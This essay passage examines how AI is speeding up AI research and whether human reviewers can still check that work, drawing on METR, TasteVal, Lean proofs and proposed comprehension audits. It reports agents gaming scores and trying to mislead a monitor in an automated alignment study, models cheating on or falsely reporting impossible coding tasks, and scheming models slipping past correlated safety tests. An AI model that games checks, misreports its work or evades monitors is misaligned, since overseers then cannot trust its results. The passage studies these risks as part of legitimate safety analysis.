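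It is harder to say how much this speeds up research. Anthropic has published two relevant figures, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produced a third after working inside Anthropic from August to October 2026.

| At Anthropic | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 2024 | 8 |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output, March 2026 | The same work without AI | 4 |
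| Pace at which models improve, October 2026 | March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 |

Anthropic says the first figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. It also thinks the staff's estimate, the median of 130 answers, is somewhat too high. METR's figure comes closest to measuring research progress, but it is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate draws on an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The ratio falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

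METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Globaia, which summarises the assessment, adds that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, so the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads probably includes little of the most important work.

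### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in 50% of attempts. This measures how hard a task the model can do, and the model may finish much faster than the person did.

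In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But people differ a lot in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as that difference would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours.

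Equal proportional increases in time horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So some of the early growth in time horizons, though not the recent growth, was easier than it looked.

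A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, so someone has to check which ones it got wrong. Unlike much research, METR's new long tasks have answers that are easy to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. For example, code can pass its tests and still be unusable for other reasons.

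### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well human experts and AI models choose experiments, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each expert or model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, AI would have matched the best human attempts about three and a half months before reaching the level of Opus 5.5.

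The coding agent in TasteVal does the work of Gertrude Blanch's human computers, and Opus 5.5 does some of the planning, which was Blanch's job. When machines took over the arithmetic, the human computers who became programmers moved into planning. Researchers who have stopped writing code have made a similar move, from carrying out experiments to choosing them. TasteVal suggests that AI is already overtaking them at choosing experiments too.

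Anthropic had found earlier signs of this in its own records. It identified 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, then showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 64 per cent.

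This is weaker evidence than TasteVal because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had done badly, and the judge was also a Claude model. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. Anthropic uses the test to compare models over time and doesn't treat it as a fair contest with people.

AI does much worse at some other kinds of planning. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be because success at these tasks is harder to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn needed measurable results to calculate efficiency, but the only test of a proposed evaluation was whether experienced evaluators thought it was good. If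 so, designing and judging evaluations may remain human work for longer than choosing experiments, though METR reports that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Some alignment research has measurable results, and AI can already do a good deal of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known failures to fix. They included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to obey a harmful request. For each failure, the agents had to find a way of training a small model so that it failed less often. They worked as follows:

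1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five other agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
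5. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result for all five agents to see. The agents then tried again.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would get 0.5, because it had closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops sharply when a method barely improves one of them. If a method scored 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 0.34, but the geometric mean would be 0.17. If it made no improvement on the third benchmark, the geometric mean would be zero. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

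The researchers hid one more benchmark for each failure from the agents. The highest-ranked method for each of the ten failures also improved the score on that hidden benchmark. The gains persisted when the researchers used selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures, and the researchers tested them the same way as the agents' methods. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general ability.

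The people had a serious disadvantage because they could not see a result and try again, while the agents had about 150 scored attempts at each failure. Picking the method with the highest of so many scores also exaggerates how good that method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score up or down by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people could choose the benchmarks, let AI search for promising methods and then refine the best ones.

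They also tested whether the agents did better with a human idea to start from. The results were about the same in 30 runs with one and 30 without. An expert's advice on where to start therefore made little difference, but the agents may still have needed human ideas, since both groups had read the same survey of earlier research.

The monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. In eight attempts, the agent tried to mislead the monitor. One agent planned to disguise a banned method and defend it as "a generic pressure pattern". Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 attempts, none of which had produced a winning method.

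The true rate could be higher. The agents, the monitor and the model that confirmed each case of cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have had the same blind spots, just as two of Maskelyne's computers could have relied on the same misprinted table. Chen and colleagues also say the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might avoid it more often.

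In a further experiment, another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to fix the ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of those failures. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The early version's score is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only the failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

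The study's main limit, as its title indicates, is that it covered failures researchers had already identified and built tests for. Chen and colleagues chose such problems partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that errors in automated alignment research are harder to spot when success depends on human judgement. A model could also improve on every benchmark and still behave badly in real use, or lose an ability that nobody tested. The study did not check whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. The best alignment researchers, with more time and resources, might also have had better ideas than these 28.

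### Human review of open-source code

If AI does more of the research, its safety depends more on the people who review the results. Companies' internal reviews are mostly secret, so Bodkin and colleagues looked at open-source AI projects, where anyone can read the code and the comments on it. A contributor submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and others can comment on particular lines before someone merges it.

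Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations. They compared January to March 2024, before coding agents were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026. For each merged change that someone other than the author had reviewed, they counted the human comments within eight weeks and divided by the number of lines changed. They capped the count at 20 comments per reviewer per change so that a few long arguments would not distort the result.

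| | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 4.0 |
| June 2026, changes with no sign of AI | 1.8 |
| June 2026, changes with signs of AI | 1.4 |

People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, much as in 2024. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI, but this gap disappears when projects with more contributors are given more weight. Review fell most clearly for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, presumably with a lot of automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30 per cent by 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the 2026 figure was about 40 per cent.

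Reviewers may not be doing less work even though they leave fewer comments per line, because there is far more code. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in spring 2026 as in early 2024. If comments per line fell to 46 per cent of their earlier level, total comments on that contributor's code would have risen by about 30 per cent (2.8 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3). This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different groups of contributors, but it suggests that reviewers are doing about as much work as before, or slightly more, spread over nearly three times as much code.

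The decline could also have harmless causes. AI reviewers may now deal with small problems before a person looks, and the line counts include automatically generated files that nobody needs to read closely. The comparison between code with and without AI is also unreliable, because many tools leave no trace. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of AI in 17 per cent of changes by spring 2026 and call this a minimum. Some of the changes with no sign of AI must have been AI-written, which may be why comments fell almost as much in that group.

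### Too little time or too little ability

If reviewers miss a mistake because they have too little time, a company could help by slowing down or hiring more people. Reviewers who lack the ability to find the mistake would still miss it if they had another day to look, so they would need training or practice.

Both the open-source figures and Anthropic's mostly suggest a lack of time. Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code. If those colleagues now produce eight times as much, reading it with the same care would take the whole working day. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with Claude.

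Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code. In an analysis of past incidents on claude.ai, the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Engineers had missed these bugs, so the analysis shows only what Claude can add to human review. To know whether Claude could replace human review, Anthropic would also have to count the bugs that engineers catch and Claude misses.

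Staff accounts are less clear-cut. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that there was "really no choice" but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another had produced. About one model generation earlier, people were still reading the code. The post could mean that there is too much to read, that it is too hard to follow, or both. An Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months, which may affect their ability later even if it doesn't yet.

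Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more, comes closest to describing a loss of ability. He wrote that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". A researcher in that position reads an AI system's summary of an experiment instead of the code or data. More time would help only if the researcher used it to read the code and data and could still understand them.

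Published company data can't show how much of the problem is ability. OpenAI and Anthropic both report how often people step in to correct AI agents. At Anthropic, the rate has been falling for a year, including on the hardest tasks. This could be because the agents are making fewer mistakes or because people are noticing fewer of them. Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, but a Claude model decides what counts as success.

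Bodkin and colleagues found no company that publishes a measure of whether its staff understand what the agents produce. They propose testing this with interviews called comprehension audits. Until someone runs such tests, the best evidence about ability comes from experiments like Shen and Tamkin's, which studied developers outside the leading AI companies. People who are too busy to read code can also get out of practice and lose the ability to understand it.

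### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what skilled outsiders can do when they have time and access. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research in May 2026. The section relied partly on a staff survey, and METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

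The next report, in August, said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR also read a less definite private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

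The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the earlier pace (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

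This review was part of the same eleven-week project as the estimate of Anthropic's pace. The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. As an outside reviewer, METR accepted no payment, but it used Anthropic's AI for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR's October 2026 review covered the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

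Access affected METR's judgement here too. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No reader of the public report could have discovered this, however much skill or time they had. Because METR's agreement depended mainly on what the July models could not do, it would have to assess the risk again for more capable ones.

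## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The history of the human computers suggests an argument for keeping skilled reviewers of AI research in practice:

1. Hand work taught people to judge results.
2. Automation removed the hand work.
3. Checking survived where some people kept that judgement or rebuilt it.
4. AI research is now in the same position.
5. So organisations must protect the practice of the people who evaluate AI research.

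The claims about computing are roughly true, although the evidence for some is thin. It is much harder to show that AI research is in the same position.

### The claims about computing

Hand work taught some people to judge results. Working at a desk calculator, Wilkinson learned to check his answers by substituting them back into the equations, and a computer at Muroc who knew what the lines on the film meant could tell when a pressure was wrong. But Blanch's adding clerks did as much hand work as anyone, and most of them could not have said whether a table was right. People seem to have learned judgement by following a whole problem and finding out why an answer was wrong, which the clerks rarely did.

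Mathematicians make a similar claim about their own students. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), which objects to AI companies using famous unsolved problems as a benchmark. According to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, 2026), the declaration says that mathematicians set problems partly so that students develop the abilities they need for research. This is the opinion of experienced teachers, not a measurement, but Shen and Tamkin's quiz results are consistent with it.

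Automation was only one reason people stopped calculating by hand. Langley's engineers had handed their calculations to a separate staff by 1935, twelve years before the laboratory had an automatic computer. ENIAC's programmers had an automatic computer but still kept desk calculators and worked through small cases themselves. Who did hand calculations therefore depended on how an office divided its work as well as on which machines it bought. An AI company also has some choice about how to divide its work.

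The weakest of the three claims is that checking survived where people kept their judgement. Historians know mostly about checks that worked and were recorded. Nobody seems to have compared computing centres that kept skilled checkers with centres that didn't. Intel also found the Pentium fault through its own tests, so Nicely was not the only safeguard. He relied on mathematics and programming rather than routine hand calculation, which suggests that people can learn to judge results without that practice.

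### The optimistic reading

The same history also supports a more optimistic conclusion. People almost stopped calculating by hand, and calculation became faster and far more reliable. Even the faulty Pentium made far fewer mistakes than any human computer. Some people moved on to programming and analysing errors, and their work produced checks, such as Wilkinson's error analysis, that were better than the old ones. They would have had less time for this work if computing offices had made everyone keep calculating by hand to stay in practice.

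In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, changed with symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. Nguyen expects AI to continue the pattern. People took decades and thousands of pages to prove the classification of finite simple groups, and the proof is already more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks groups of mathematicians can interpret AI's work as they do each other's.

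The main reply is that AI is also taking over the higher-level work. A human computer who learned FORTRAN moved into work that people went on doing for more than sixty years. Researchers who move from writing code to choosing experiments may have much less time in their new work, judging by the TasteVal results. Chen and colleagues' agents did about as well without a human idea to start from. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers cost $150 an hour. At those prices, a company has little reason to keep people choosing experiments unless it values what they learn by doing it.

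People could move up again, to deciding what research should achieve and what would count as success. In Chen and colleagues' study, people chose the ten failures. But the optimistic reading holds only if people keep this work long enough to become good at it, and if they can learn it without doing the lower-level work. Many of the first programmers had calculated by hand, so their success doesn't show that people can learn this way.

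### Mathematics and the Lean proof checker

AI's progress in mathematics is the closest modern parallel to the shift from human to machine computing, because a proof, like a sum, is either right or wrong. Mathematicians can write proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a computer then checks every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly AI has taken over writing these proofs. People spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026, AI at Anthropic wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

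Computer-checked proofs in mathematics support the optimists. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which says that one quantity calculated from a grid of numbers is far harder to compute than another that looks very similar. Both proofs came with Lean code, which a computer can check, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that this certifies them well beyond what a journal would normally demand (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Without such a check, simple mistakes still get through. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and a sign error has since led to the retraction of three, none of which had Lean code.

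But Lean cannot check whether a statement means what its readers think it means. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It is easy to write a version in Lean that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

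A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the missing condition at once, because that statement is only two lines long. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. The post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part covering the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but anyone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean" would have been wrong for about one result in eight.

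Running more checkers does not close this gap. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, describes running six separate checkers on 26 of the site's own Lean files. The checkers accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, also distinguishes whether a statement has a proof from whether it is the intended statement. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead and recommends the strictest checks for both.

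A Lean proof also does not show that the written explanation is right. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a model a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked to turn the argument into Lean, the model found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean therefore accepted the theorem although the written argument was false.

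Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version requires five. The theorem is proved either way, and they do not say that the paper's estimate is false. But a mathematician who uses that estimate in other work is relying on a statement that Lean has not checked.

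The usual remedy would be for people to read the proof, but that is becoming difficult. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November, and the proof comes with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. The written papers are shorter but not always clearer. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, describes OpenAI's proof of it as impossible to read without AI help.

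In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. Most people believe most theorems on authority, so this is a weak reason to doubt the results, though a better reason to worry about how many people will understand them.

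### The spanning tree paper

People with the right knowledge can still make sense of AI's ideas. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds it in time proportional to the size of the network without using random choices, which researchers had been trying to do for decades. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, the three write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. They verified the work carefully, then simplified and clarified it.

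*Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), on a related problem, includes a similar note. Its researchers developed the ideas behind two theorems in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra and verified the results themselves.

Checking an algorithm like this takes more than running it. A programmer could try it on thousands of networks and compare the answers with those of an older method, much as the Tables Project tested its products against key values, but no number of trials can prove that the algorithm is fast on every network. To show that, somebody has to follow the argument or put it into a form that Lean can check. Khanna, Putterman and Song could follow it because they knew the field. Students who hand such problems to AI from the start may never learn enough to do the same.

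### Bowkis and colleagues' argument

A theorem can be stated formally, though the statement can be thousands of lines long, but nobody has a formal statement of "this AI system is safe to release". Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is why automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage it.

In one proposed scenario, each AI system in a series helps researchers study the next. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Before releasing the system, its developers need the estimate to be low and calibrated, so that if they released a hundred systems with an estimated risk of 1 per cent each, about one would be scheming.

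Producing the assessment involves fuzzy tasks. Some are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers have to decide how far the results of an honesty test on a weaker model apply to a stronger one, and how to combine many studies that share assumptions.

Human scientists make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists could safely wait for better evidence, but a developer who has already released a dangerous system may not get it in time to prevent harm.

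Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors may be harder to find when AI does the research:

1. Training on human approval makes research look right to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss.
2. AI agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model under test what the test was for.
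3. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to go wrong together.
4. Agents produce so much research that reviewers have less time for each study and more connections between studies to miss.
5. Solutions for systems far more capable than people may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

When agents make the same mistakes, they create Maskelyne's problem of shared error on a larger scale. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies all find no sign of it. Each study would miss a scheming model half the time and would never flag one that isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten rest on a false assumption that would make them miss any scheming model. The chance that the model is scheming is then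 about 9 per cent, and would stay there even if ninety more studies of the same kind found nothing.

Chen and colleagues found signs that AI research clusters in this way. Of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If that approach had a hidden flaw, nearly all the methods would share it. However, the agents had read the same survey and could see each other's results, and people in that situation might also converge. An AI judge rated the human ideas for this problem slightly less novel than the agents' winning method.

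### Differences from early computers

A sum has a right answer, but human computing also involved judgement. Skopinski and Johnson had to decide whether a gap of 18.6 nautical miles was small enough to ignore. Still, they knew the size of the gap and could in principle account for all of it. For much alignment evidence, by contrast, nobody can calculate the correct answer afterwards.

Errors also arise differently. Whether a tube failed in ENIAC did not depend on how likely the operator was to notice. Training on human approval can make a model's errors depend on what reviewers are likely to notice. In a made-up example, a model starts with 1,000 errors, half obvious and half subtle. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. Training then removes errors in the same proportions, leaving 50 obvious errors and 450 subtle ones.

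| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 500 | 50 |
| Subtle errors | 500 | 450 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 500 | 90 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 500 | 410 |

The model now makes half as many errors, but reviewers catch only 18 per cent of them, down from 50 per cent. If reviewers judged the model by the errors they caught, they would think errors had fallen by 82 per cent, even though the number they missed had fallen by only 18 per cent.

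People also adjust their work to suit a checker, as Maskelyne's two copyists did when they gave the comparer the agreement he was looking for. Training, by contrast, makes this adjustment systematically and in every copy of a model at once. Tests cited by Bowkis and colleagues provide some evidence of the result. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29 per cent. These tasks were extreme, and the testers caught the cheating.

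The two cases also differ in pace. Langley's human computers had about twenty years to adapt, whereas at Anthropic AI went from writing a few per cent of new code to writing most of it in about fifteen months. One advantage of this speed is that, for now, most evaluators learned their jobs before AI could do them. A shortage of people with that experience would appear only later, as may have happened with telephone operators.

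Finally, the people who planned a calculation used to understand the method. Blanch knew why a worksheet should work, so when a result looked wrong she could say what it ought to have been. AI agents now often supply the method, and people have to work out afterwards why it succeeds. Companies can make this easier. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to reject any method whose written description didn't match its code. But the monitor was another copy of the same model, and a description can be accurate without explaining why the method works.

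### Objections

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons and examples to suggest that reviewers miss more errors in AI-written alignment research than in human-written research, but they do not measure whether this happens. Some of their reasons could also support the opposite conclusion. An AI system that makes unfamiliar mistakes may avoid many familiar ones, and training could improve the research faster than it makes the remaining errors harder to find, as in the example above.

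A stronger objection is that researchers may be able to make most of the important work measurable, as Chen and colleagues did for ten known failures. If they could turn every new failure into a good set of benchmarks, much less would depend on anyone's judgement of a finished paper. But somebody would first have to notice the failure and choose the benchmarks. The choice matters because the improvement did not generalise when agents trained against only one benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may have no benchmark.

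Developers could also proceed in small steps. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, they should find most mistakes while the consequences are still small. This is a reasonable hope for now, since Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. It will be hard to tell when that changes, because a safe model and one that has learned to pass the test would get the same result.

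AI could also help with the judging. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person only has to judge one disputed point. Another proposal is to train AI on tasks with known answers and hope the skill carries over to fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues consider these the leading approaches, but neither is ready. Smaller questions can still be fuzzy, existing methods do not combine correlated answers well, and nobody can directly measure whether a skill has carried over to tasks that can't be scored.

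This also complicates the conclusion that organisations must protect evaluators' practice. Bowkis and colleagues think that choosing and training human judges more carefully would help, but probably not enough. Human computers could learn from practice because their errors usually showed up in a column of differences or a sum that should have been zero. An evaluator who never finds out whether a safety judgement was right could practise for years without improving. The historical argument is therefore strongest for the parts of evaluation where people can discover their mistakes, such as reading code, rerunning an experiment or checking that a formal statement matches the claim.

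## Proposals for keeping human evaluators competent

The most detailed proposal for keeping evaluators competent is the comprehension audit, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026. In an audit, technical experts question the people responsible for a piece of research to find out whether they understand it. Those people act as evaluators whenever they accept something an AI agent has produced.

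### Comprehension audits

An audit covers one "contribution", meaning a piece of work that changes what a company builds or believes, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to the way it trains a model. A contribution can involve hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did. The procedure would go like this:

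1. Auditors spend months inside the company, learning its systems and following its code and experiments. They need to know as much as a specialist in the field.
2. They choose contributions within a fixed budget. They pick some at random and others because the work is important or because something looks wrong, for example if a team's output has tripled while its review comments have become rarer.
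3. They prepare their questions without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold.
4. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what it built, why it built it that way and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer for them. They must also say if they learned an answer only after finishing the work.
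5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the contribution, including internal ones, until the auditors have verified that the team has closed the gap. A unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything.
6. The team or its managers can appeal to a review board. The pause continues during the appeal. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the team time to study.

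The auditors expect three depths of understanding:

| Depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, the behaviour of the code and the research process |
| Familiar | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inner workings of a model and the root causes of its behaviour |

Nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does, so the last row only requires the team to know as much about this as the rest of the field does.

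At least one person on the team has to be able to answer questions about each important aspect. Similarly, at the Mathematical Tables Project, Blanch and a few colleagues understood the methods, but most of the staff did not. This arrangement can break down if those few people leave. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) therefore includes the ability to renew understanding as members change in its definition of collective understanding. Under Bodkin and colleagues' rules, when an expert on an important system leaves, the people still building on that expert's work would have about two months to learn it.

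Two invented cases show what would separate a pass from a fail. In one, a team has built a program that runs many training experiments, ranks the resulting models and automatically forwards the best. The team leader explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in a stopped run's missing scores with the median of the completed runs. If three completed runs scored 60, 70 and 80 on a safety test, a run that crashed before the test would get 70 and rank above the one that scored 60. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened, so the team fails, even though colleagues had reviewed every change to the code.

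In the other case, an engineer sees a suspicious benchmark result, reruns the test and keeps only the second result. When the auditor asks why, the engineer admits to having no good reason. The team still passes, because it understood what it had done and the mistake was one of scientific judgement. Research can therefore pass an audit and still reach the wrong conclusion. This seriously limits the use of audits in alignment research, where Bowkis and colleagues expect the most dangerous errors to be errors of judgement.

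### What ten audits can show

Auditors could examine only a small part of a company's research. If teams don't understand 20 per cent of their contributions, the chance that ten random audits all land on contributions that their teams do understand is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Ten audits therefore have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one contribution that its team doesn't understand.

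This assumes that the auditors choose at random from a large number of contributions across the whole company. If they took all ten from two teams, they could easily miss a problem in a third. It also assumes that an audit never misses poor understanding. The last column of this table shows the chance of finding at least one case if audits miss half of the cases they examine.

| Contributions poorly understood | Audits miss nothing | Audits miss half |
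|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 22% |
| 10% | 65% | 40% |
| 20% | 89% | 65% |

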